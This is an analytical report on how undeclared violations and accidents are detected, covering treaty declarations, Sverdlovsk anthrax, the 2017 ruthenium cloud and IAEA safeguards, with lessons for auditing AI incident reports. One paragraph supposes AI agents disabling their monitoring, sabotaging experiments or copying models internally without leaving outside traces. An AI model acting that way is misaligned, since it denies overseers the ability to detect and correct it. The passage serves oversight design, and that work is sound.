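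If a government admits a treaty violation on Form F, that is strong evidence the violation happened, because governments have little reason to invent their own violations. The form is much weaker evidence about anything left undeclared, because a government that wants to end a scandal has good reason to admit only what others already know. The same caution applies when an AI company or a government discloses an incident that journalists were about to reveal.

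The earlier Soviet reports show how a completed form can mislead more than an empty one. Suppose an analyst in 1988 thought there was a 30% chance that a certain state had a secret weapons programme, and then received a full, unremarkable report from it. The effect depends on how often states with secret programmes send such reports:

| How often a guilty state sends a full report, compared with an innocent one | Probability of a secret programme after a full report |
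|---|---|
| One fifth as often | 8% |
| Equally often | 30% |
| One and a half times as often | 39% |

An analyst who assumed the first row was right would have stopped worrying about the state. The Soviet case fits the second or third row better, because a government with a secret to protect has good reason to keep its paperwork in order, while an innocent one may have nobody to do it. If the form had come back empty, the analyst would probably have kept their estimate near 30% and looked for other evidence.

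We can't infer how common false declarations are from one famous deception. Defectors and the collapse of a state exposed it, and both are rare, so the list of known false declarations is incomplete. But the case does show that a country can have a perfect reporting record while committing a serious and continuing violation.

Participation tables can mislead in the same way. Between 2017 and 2021, Russia and China reported every year, while New Zealand missed 2018. A transparency score based on how often countries reported would have ranked New Zealand below both, but few analysts would conclude that New Zealand was the most likely of the three to be hiding a weapons programme.

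### Can the forms support a judgment about compliance?

It may seem unfair to criticise the forms for failing to expose the Soviet programme. Feakes told governments in 2025 that CBMs "were not designed to be tools for assessing compliance", and that they are not formal declarations or a substitute for verification. Russia and Iran made similar points at the same meeting. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports broad agreement that the forms contain too little detail to assess a state's compliance.

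The objection is also practical, because states send the reports voluntarily, or at least without a legal duty, and might stop if others treated them as evidence for a prosecution. Several interviewees wanted some way to check the reports but feared that it would seem confrontational and reduce participation. They preferred friendly requests for clarification, less formal than the consultations the treaty already provides for.

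However, governments agreed in 1986 that the reports should reduce suspicions and increase confidence that members were implementing the treaty. It is hard to see how a report could do that without affecting opinions about compliance. Some governments already choose which reports to read according to whom they suspect. If readers are going to draw conclusions anyway, it is better that they know which conclusions the forms can support.

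A report alone can't clear a state, as the Soviet example shows, but it can raise a useful question when it conflicts with another source. If a state declares no high-containment laboratory but its scientists publish work that would normally require one, other governments can ask about the discrepancy. It may reflect a difference in definitions. A refusal to answer, or an answer that later proves false, is much better evidence than the original gap. Panama suggested at the 2025 meeting that reports could help indicate where to carry out on-site inspections if the treaty ever provides for them, and Switzerland proposed considering whether some of the forms could become legally binding declarations.

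This approach needs somebody to compare the sources, and governments disagree about who should do it. Switzerland favored having the support unit compile factual information from the reports, not just count them. Iran wanted it made clear that this information would not come from open sources. That restriction would remove much of the benefit, because someone who reads only a government's declarations is unlikely to find what it omitted.

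Governments can also use the design of the forms against each other. Russia has proposed that states declare their military biological activities in other countries, which are a real gap in Form A. One interviewee wanted this kind of information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously, given its apparent motive and the risk that the answers would be used for disinformation. Others feared that the proposal would cast suspicion on legitimate scientific cooperation. Any international AI form would face similar disputes, since a country could propose fields to embarrass its rivals and oppose any that would expose its own problems.

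More detailed forms would help readers but could reduce the number of states that reply. CBW Events also describes the risk that simpler forms would attract more reports but make each one less useful. A possible compromise is to keep the basic form short and reserve detailed questions for states with large biological industries or military programmes, since they have more to declare and usually more staff to prepare the declarations.

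### Where reform stands in December 2026

The treaty's members set up a working group in 2022 to propose ways to strengthen it, including its reporting system and possible verification. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block its report. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had formally agreed on the whole section on confidence-building measures (CBMs), after a final delay when Iran and the United States asked for more time.

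That agreement is provisional because, under the usual diplomatic rule, governments may withdraw support for individual paragraphs if the group fails to adopt the complete report. One of the unresolved issues was how far countries may restrict transfers of biological materials and technology, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described as deeply contested. Disagreement over transfers could therefore block changes to the reporting system that no government still opposes.

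The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, noted in a video message that day that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The annual meeting of members follows on 14–16 December, and a review conference in 2027 will consider the group's work.

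The treaty would still have no inspectors even if the session succeeded. Much of the August bargaining over verification was about which subjects future discussions might cover, so governments will probably have to judge each other's biological programmes from voluntary forms and their own intelligence for years.

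## Accidents that governments denied: anthrax in 1979 and ruthenium in 2017

Outsiders can sometimes establish that an accident happened even when the responsible government denies it. Two well-documented cases are an anthrax epidemic in the Soviet Union in 1979 and a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that crossed Europe in 2017. Convincing evidence of where the anthrax came from took 15 years to appear. Scientists knew within days that a large amount of ruthenium had been released, but Russian authorities have repeatedly denied that the suspected plant was involved.

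### Sverdlovsk: bad meat or a leak

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. US analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which seemed plausible because anthrax was endemic among the region's livestock and people can catch it from infected animals.

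Soviet doctors gave a fuller account when they visited the United States in 1988. They said 96 people had fallen ill and 64 of them had died, with 79 of the cases being intestinal anthrax and 17 skin infections. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had earlier asked to review the evidence, called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported that explanation.

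Meselson had reasons to distrust the American account. It relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing extraordinary. The same intelligence agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain", and that accusation had been discredited. The timing also seemed wrong, because deaths continued for nearly two months, although experts thought that inhaled anthrax made people ill within days. US analysts explained the later deaths by supposing that those victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the leak.

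Neither side could prove its case while the city was closed to foreigners. In May 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, gave no details, and the head of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament then expressed doubt. Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned in August 1993.

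### How the team found the date and the place

Local medical officials said that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, read gravestones, and obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

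All but one of the 42 people in the autopsy notes were on the compensation list. Capture-recapture with these two lists gives an estimate of about 70 deaths. That could be too low, because the lists probably share sources and the team did no interviews inside Compound 19. But the 61 legible gravestones in the anthrax section of the cemetery also matched the compensation list, which makes the rumours of a thousand deaths hard to believe. The Soviet doctors' figure of 64 deaths was therefore about right, even though their explanation was wrong. Likewise, an accurate count in an AI incident report would not guarantee that the stated cause was true.

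The autopsies provided the first evidence against contaminated meat as the cause. Tissue from between the victims' lungs showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. This established that the victims had breathed in the bacteria, but not where the bacteria had come from.

The team then worked out where the patients had been. Of 66 patients with known home and work addresses, nine neither lived nor regularly worked in the south of the city, where most cases occurred. Five of the nine had attended military reserve classes in the first week of April at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home each evening. If they caught anthrax there, it must have been during the day that week.

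Meselson and colleagues next mapped where each patient had probably been during the day. They found that 57 of the 66 had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

Wind records narrowed the date to 2 April. An airport 10 km from the strip had logged the wind every three hours, and a research centre in Colorado held copies. Between the reservists' arrival on 2 April and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. It came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month, so the match was unlikely to be a coincidence.

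Livestock died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km from Compound 19. The first animal deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, three days after the wind blew that way and almost as soon as people fell ill. One document mentions a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, too early for a leak on 2 April, but the team found no record of a diagnosis. Contaminated meat could explain why both animals and people fell ill, but it would be very strange for both sets of cases to lie along the path of one day's wind.

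Old experiments on monkeys explained the late deaths by showing that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, with illness starting 2 to about 90 days after exposure. The longest delay among the people who died in Sverdlovsk was 43 days, so one release could account for all the deaths, and the American theory of a second wave from infected meat was unnecessary.

Finally, the team used a standard model of how a cloud spreads in the wind, which produced a long, narrow zone like the one on the map. The results also countered a Russian official's objection that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the compound. Between 0.3 and 3 km downwind, the dose at the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40, but the cloud also widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its full width falls only by a factor of 4.

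### What the map could not show

Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many spores it takes to kill a person. In 1986, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had put the release at up to 10 kg, more than 10,000 times the top of that range. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented the lower figure.

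The amount mattered because a gram could have escaped from vaccine research, which the treaty allows, while kilograms would suggest weapons production. Even a correct estimate wouldn't have settled the question, since a weapons factory can also have a small leak. The 1994 study didn't determine what the compound was doing or what had caused the release, and it couldn't explain why no victim was younger than 24.

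Former insiders supplied some of the missing details. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He also said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. In 1998 a Russian general still insisted that the site had held only a few ampoules for testing vaccines. The evidence for an airborne leak from Compound 19 is very strong. The filter account is probably right, but it depends much more on trusting particular witnesses.

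### A radioactive cloud with no declared source

On Monday 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory told colleagues abroad that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel, in the air in Milan. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported it later that day. The laboratories were sharing results through the Ring of Five, an informal network that began with five countries in the 1980s and later grew to include laboratories in 22 countries (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019, *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*).

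Monitoring stations pump air through a filter, usually for a day or a week, and a laboratory measures the radiation from what the filter caught. The Milan reading was at least a hundred times the smallest amount these laboratories can typically detect, but it was harmless. Scientists had not found ruthenium-106 in the global atmosphere since the Chernobyl accident in 1986, so the reading could not be confused with a normal background level.

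Masson and colleagues gathered more than 1,100 air measurements and about 200 measurements of fallout on the ground, from some 330 places. They first considered what kind of accident could have produced these readings. A reactor accident would have released many radioactive substances together, but the filters contained almost nothing unusual except ruthenium. A melted medical source was far too small, since matching the estimated release would have taken about 25 million of the sources typically used to treat eye cancer. Mountain stations mostly measured less ruthenium than stations in nearby valleys, which counted against Russian officials' suggestion that a satellite had burned up, because that should have left more ruthenium higher in the air. The remaining explanation was an accident in reprocessing, in which a plant chemically separates used nuclear fuel.

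Locating the source took more care, because the highest raw reading came from Romania, where stations changed their filters several times a day. If a cloud passes in one day, a filter used only that day might show 70 units, while one used all week would show 10 because six days of clean air dilute the result. Once Masson and colleagues converted the readings to a common seven-day period, Romania's no longer stood out.

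The frequent Romanian samples also showed the cloud moving west. Stations in the east of the country detected it on 29 September, and it was gone by 4 October. It was already wide enough to reach many stations at once, so it must have come from far away.

A weather model, run backwards from the Romanian station with the highest reading, traced the air across Ukraine to Russia. Two of the calculated paths passed close to Mayak, a large reprocessing complex in the southern Urals. If Mayak was the source, the release happened between the evening of 25 September and noon on 26 September, Universal Time. The dates are less certain if the release came from somewhere else.

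Modellers estimate the size of the release by running such models many times. They assume a place and time, calculate what each station should have measured, and adjust the assumptions until the results match the measurements. Concentrations rise in proportion to the amount released. For example, if a model predicts 0.2 units at a station for every terabecquerel released (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second) and the station measured 50, the release was about 250 terabecquerels, which is the figure Masson and colleagues give. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* describes how the French radiation protection institute used this approach during the event and quickly identified the southern Urals as the most likely origin.

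Scientists estimated the age of the fuel from traces of a second isotope, ruthenium-103. Half of it decays in 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 falls by half about every 44 days. From the measured ratio, they estimated that the fuel had left its reactor 530 to 590 days earlier. The French plant at La Hague waits at least four years before it reprocesses fuel. Mayak had a reason to reprocess fuel sooner, because it had an order for a very intense cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy, which would have been much easier to make from fresh fuel. Mayak cancelled the order shortly after the release.

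### What Russia admitted, and how sure we can be

On 9 October, regional authorities in the Urals ruled out a release from their territory. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, described the ruthenium as natural background radiation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies Nuclear Incident as Monitors Record Abnormal Radiation Levels* (2017). But on 21 November, Russia's state weather service confirmed the contamination, though not its source, when it said it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September.

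Rosatom replied the next day that there had been no incidents at any of its sites. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* quotes Rosatom's later defence that a release of 250 terabecquerels would have set off alarms at Mayak, that an independent laboratory had checked 250 employees and found no excess exposure, and that the cerium work had involved material with barely any ruthenium in it. Outsiders could have tested some of these claims at the site. European regulators asked about taking measurements there but did not get a positive answer, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*.

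The absence of heavy contamination near Mayak is the best evidence on Rosatom's side. A French non-governmental group took eight soil samples around the complex, none closer than 16 km, and only one contained an abnormal amount of ruthenium. Masson and colleagues thought eight samples could easily have missed the path of the cloud. Most of the highest Russian fallout readings came from within 20 km of Mayak, which points the other way, but they noted that people take more measurements near nuclear plants, so a cluster of positive results there proves little by itself.

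Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, later examined stable ruthenium on a filter from Vienna. Its isotopes matched used fuel from a Russian-designed type of civilian reactor, and didn't match the production of plutonium for weapons. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one version of that reactor. The different conclusions about the release are not equally secure:

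| Conclusion | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A large release happened in late September 2017 | Measurements from hundreds of places | Practically certain |
| It came from the region between the Volga and the Urals | Models from several institutes | Very high |
| It came from Mayak | Air paths, type of fuel, few other plants able to do the work | High, but no on-site confirmation |
| It happened during work on the cerium source | Age of the fuel, cancelled order | Plausible |

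Some official bodies were more cautious. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Germany's radiation protection office considered the southern Urals a highly probable origin but could not rule out other parts of southern Russia. An international commission set up by a Russian institute met twice in 2018 and reached no joint conclusion on the source, although it agreed that about 100 terabecquerels had been released. Even that lower figure is nearly 200 times the amount of ruthenium-106 that escaped in an explosion at another Russian reprocessing plant in 1993.

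### Did the rule made after Chernobyl help?

The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident two days after the explosion, and only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Governments responded by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* puts the number of parties at 136. Article 5 requires a notifying state to give the information it has about the time, location, facility, cause and size of a release, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). After the 2017 ruthenium release, scientists had to spend years estimating these details.

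Russia is a party to the convention, but the duty applies only if a release could cross a border and be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The levels in Europe were harmless, so even a government that knew about the accident could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone. The threshold also leaves out danger to people living near the plant. And the state where the accident happened is usually the first to judge whether the release meets the threshold, when nobody else knows enough to disagree.

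On 7 October 2017, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked 43 states for measurements and possible sources. None reported an accident or a known source. These answers were in effect nil reports, and at least one was very probably false. The government may not have lied deliberately, since the plant could have misled its own regulator. The request was still useful because it brought measurements together. But the monitoring networks that European countries had strengthened after Chernobyl did far more to expose the release than the notification rule did.

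### The conditions for seeing from outside

In both cases, the effects reached people outside the responsible organisation's control. The ruthenium crossed borders within days, so foreign laboratories could measure it. The anthrax escaped from a military compound but stayed inside the Soviet Union, and foreigners couldn't examine the evidence until the country collapsed. In the meantime, the Soviet Union began making annual declarations under the biological weapons treaty, but they contained no useful information about the leak.

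Both investigations also had many independent measurements. In Sverdlovsk, the locations of the victims and infected sheep showed roughly where the anthrax had spread, and an airport had recorded the wind for unrelated reasons. A government can suppress one witness fairly easily, but it is much harder to alter hundreds of records kept by people who don't know that they will matter. Investigators then used physical models to connect these records to a place and a date. The models relied on the known laws of air movement and the known decay rate of ruthenium, which a government can't change.

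Investigators settled most of the remaining questions about Sverdlovsk once they had access to people and documents. No foreign team got similar access to Mayak, which is a large part of why the ruthenium release is less certainly attributed to it. An accident is also easier to identify when the substance released has a low background level. Ruthenium-106 in the air always needs an explanation, but anthrax occurred naturally in the Sverdlovsk region, which is partly why the story about contaminated meat lasted so long.

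These conditions are often missing even for radioactive releases. Saunier, Quélo and colleagues (2021) list several detections of radioactive iodine in Europe between 2011 and 2020, and another detection in northern Europe in June 2020, whose source location was unknown. The two famous cases left unusually good evidence, so they are not a fair sample of hidden accidents.

### Which AI incidents would leave traces?

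AI attacks on outside systems come closest to the ruthenium case. The victim has its own logs, other companies may have recorded the traffic, and the developer's government may control none of these records. A victim can therefore reveal an attack that the developer missed or concealed.

Tracing the attack to its source is harder, though, because an attacker can route traffic through computers in another country, while nobody can change the half-life of ruthenium. People also break into computers every day, so an AI attack can be mistaken for an ordinary one, just as an anthrax leak can be mistaken for a natural outbreak where the disease is common. An investigator might prove that an intrusion happened and still not know whether an AI agent acted against its instructions or a person told it to attack. The answer is probably in the developer's records.

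With other incidents, outsiders have the evidence but don't recognise it. Bias in a credit-scoring model shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions, much as the strip in Sverdlovsk appeared only when the team mapped all the victims together.

Events inside a developer's network may leave no outside trace. An agent could disable its monitoring, sabotage an experiment or copy a model to another internal server without affecting anyone else's computer. Outsiders might estimate how much computing a company does from its electricity use, but they couldn't tell from this whether anything had gone wrong. For that, they would need an employee who talks, an inspector, or logs the company has kept.

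This difference determines how reassuring it is when outsiders find nothing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a country's AI agents caused a serious incident last year. If outsiders would detect 80% of such incidents, as they might for attacks on well-monitored companies, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 8%. If they would detect only 2%, as might be true of internal events, the chance stays just under 30%. Both detection rates are invented, and the calculation assumes no false alarms.

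Keeping records from ordinary periods would improve investigators' odds. Hopp and colleagues could recognise the 2017 ruthenium as unusual because Vienna also had filters from before and after the release, which showed what normal air looked like. Companies that AI agents often connect to could keep some traffic logs from uneventful weeks, so that investigators can compare them with logs from an attack.

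## Nuclear safeguards: from checking declarations to looking for what was left out

Unlike the biological weapons declarations, nuclear safeguards include inspectors who measure what a government has declared. A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must declare all its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declaration independently, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Conclusions Presented in 2016 Safeguards Implementation Report* explains. For decades the inspectors mostly confirmed that declared material was where it should be. Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s led them to look for undeclared material as well.

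### Checking the accounts

A nuclear plant keeps accounts much as a bank does, but in kilograms. The state sends reports based on these accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and with their own measurements. The difference between what should be there and what they find is called *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

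If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it could also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales could be slightly off. The IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, so 0.4 kg would not cause much alarm.

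Measurement errors matter more in large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, ten times the amount inspectors worry about. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened or moved a container since the last measurement.

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they take a random sample. Suppose a state declares 100 cans, each holding 1.6 kg of plutonium. To divert 8 kg, it would have to empty five of them. The number of cans to measure is

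n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

where *N* is the number of cans, *d* is the number the state has falsified, and *b* is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors are willing to accept. With *N* = 100, *d* = 5 and *b* = 0.1, the answer is 37.

The chance that the sample misses a given falsified can is 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance that it misses all *d* is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula. The formula is slightly cautious because it doesn't account for inspectors never measuring the same can twice. The exact chance that a sample of 37 misses all five empty cans is 9.3%.

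The state could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 50 cans. Then *d* is 50 and inspectors need to sample only five cans, but each measurement must be accurate enough to detect a 10% shortfall. Inspectors therefore combine many quick checks with a few precise ones.

### Using the formula on incident logs

An auditor could use the same formula to decide how many logs to read. Suppose a developer reports no incidents in 10,000 agent sessions, and the auditor wants a 90% chance of finding at least one if any occurred.

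| Sessions with an unreported incident | Logs to read out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 3,691 |
| 50 | 451 |
| 500 | 46 |

A small audit can therefore detect a common failure but will probably miss a single disaster. If the auditor accepts only a 5% chance of missing everything and *d* is large, the formula gives a sample of about 3*N*/*d*, which is the rule of three again.

The calculation assumes that readers recognise every incident in the logs they read. That assumption is reasonable when looking for an empty can but optimistic when reading logs, where an unintended action can look like a successful test. If readers recognise only half of the incidents they see, the sample has to double, from 37 to 74 logs in the first example. If they recognise fewer than 37%, even reading all 100 logs once would give less than a 90% chance of finding any of the five incidents.

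A dishonest developer could also edit the logs before handing them over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy. The developer gives the inspectors a hash of each piece of data, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors then choose at random which pieces the developer must keep for later analysis. Like seals, the hashes reveal tampering without revealing the contents. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month would cost on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model.

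But *N* counts only declared items. If the developer leaves a server out of its list, the auditor could read every log on the list and still find nothing.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had a safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found nothing seriously wrong with the declared material. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made it accept inspections anywhere in the country, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons.

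That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks leaving a military site. The trucks were carrying parts of machines that use huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and later abandoned. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been visiting. Checking more of Iraq's declared fuel would not have revealed any of this.

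North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. In its first declaration, the country said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and sent the dust to laboratories. Chemical separation removes americium from plutonium, but more builds up at a known rate as one plutonium isotope decays, so the amount in a sample shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to at least three operations over several years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation.

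The inspectors had shown that the declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't tell whether it left out grams or kilograms of plutonium. They asked to visit two sites where US satellite images suggested that North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Inspectors distinguish between *correctness*, whether what a state declared is true, and *completeness*, whether it declared everything it should have. In North Korea, they could test completeness from inside a declared plant because undeclared operations had left dust there. Iraq's secret programme was mostly in places inspectors never entered, so they needed wider access to test completeness there.

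### What the Additional Protocol adds

The safeguards agreements already covered all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, but routine inspections were limited to agreed points in declared facilities. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to adopt.

Besides its uranium and plutonium, a state with the Protocol must declare things such as uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, certain research that involves no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also ask to take samples at places that the state never declared.

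The extra declarations make it harder to hide a weapons programme because each one can conflict with other evidence. If a state declares no centrifuge factory but imports the special steel that centrifuges need, inspectors have a reason to ask about it. AI reporting rules could work similarly by making states declare data centres, agent-hours and monitoring arrangements as well as incidents. If a state declared a million agent-hours but had data centres that could support a hundred times as many, it would have a discrepancy to explain.

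### Different conclusions for different levels of access

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state with a safeguards agreement. According to its *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, it must first carry out enough checks, evaluate all the relevant information it has about the state, and follow up any anomalies. The conclusion also depends on which agreements the state has.

The best result a state can get is the *broader conclusion*, which is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. Inspectors can draw it only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol. They must also have finished their evaluation and found no indication that the state diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or had undeclared nuclear material or activities. If the state has no Protocol, or they are still evaluating whether there was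 anything undeclared, they can conclude at most that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

For 2025, 75 states received the broader conclusion, and the evaluation was unfinished for another 63 with both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The number with the broader conclusion was the same as in 2024 and only six higher than in 2016. The full breakdown for 2024, from the IAEA and the Japanese research agency JAEA, shows how the results depend on access:

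| Agreements in force | States in 2024 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained peaceful |
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol | 61 | Declared material remained peaceful |
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol | 1 | None |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained peaceful |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 14 | None |
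| Agreement for particular items, outside the NPT | 3 | Those items remained peaceful |
| Voluntary agreement, nuclear-armed NPT members | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained peaceful or left safeguards as agreed |
| No safeguards agreement | 3 | None |

A country can miss out on the broader conclusion without having done anything wrong. The EU noted that Ukraine missed it again for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The inspectors found no indication of a proliferation concern there.

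None of the 15 states with a comprehensive agreement but no conclusion had been in that category a year earlier. They use an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, which exempts states with little or no nuclear material from most checks. The IAEA's board revised the standard text in 2005, and the IAEA now holds that it can no longer draw a conclusion about states that keep the old one, given the limits on its checks and the time that has passed. The change came from the IAEA's stricter view of the evidence, and these states may have behaved exactly as before.

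An AI reporting programme could do the same. If a state sent a nil report but allowed no checks, the programme would publish "no conclusion" instead of a zero, and anyone making a table of countries would have to leave that state's cell empty.

### How much "no indication" is worth

The IAEA's conclusions rest on finding "no indication" of wrongdoing. As with outside monitoring for AI incidents, this is reassuring only if the search would probably have found any wrongdoing that existed. Before 1991, inspectors had found no indication of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

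Searching every year can strengthen the evidence. These invented figures start from a 10% chance that a state has a secret programme, and show how that chance falls when inspectors find nothing:

| Chance of detecting a secret programme each year | After one year without a finding | After five years, if each year is an independent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.3% |

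The figures in the last column are optimistic because repeated searches, like repeated blank reports, are often not independent. For example, searching for five years is no better than searching for one if inspectors never visit the right building.

The IAEA publishes some figures on the size of its search. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These figures cover 191 states, an average of about 15 satellite images per state.

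An outsider can't judge from the totals alone how likely the IAEA is to find a secret plant. The IAEA mostly uses seals and cameras on declared material, so 24,000 intact seals are good evidence of correctness but very little evidence of completeness. Inspectors also concentrate on states with large nuclear industries. The detailed evaluations behind each conclusion are confidential, so outsiders largely have to trust the IAEA's judgement that it searched enough.

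An AI company or government that reports no indication of serious incidents should therefore also report what share of agent sessions it monitored and what share of incidents planted by testers it caught. These tests would measure the detection rate directly, which is very hard to do for secret nuclear facilities.

### Iran: when inspectors lose access

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped giving inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops, and the IAEA lost much of its ability to check whether Iran's declarations were complete. Since then, the IAEA has been unable to give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors could still measure the uranium that Iran declared, but in 2025 the IAEA also lost most of its ability to check whether the declarations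 were correct.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed for years to cooperate over undeclared material at several locations. That day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the same date, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran.

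The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. A year later, the IAEA could not give any information about the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

Inspectors call this a loss of *continuity of knowledge*. A measurement from May 2025 would still be useful if unbroken seals and working cameras showed that nobody had touched the containers. Without that evidence, all of the 60% uranium could be under the rubble, or Iran could have moved some or all of it to another site. The worst-case bounds on the amount diverted are therefore zero and the full 440.9 kg.

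Restoring access would not fully close the gap in inspectors' knowledge. If they returned and found 350 kg of uranium, Iran could say that bombs had destroyed the rest, and nobody would have the records to check. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* recounts that when the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and material and would explain them in due time. Iran may therefore have moved some of the uranium before the bombs fell.

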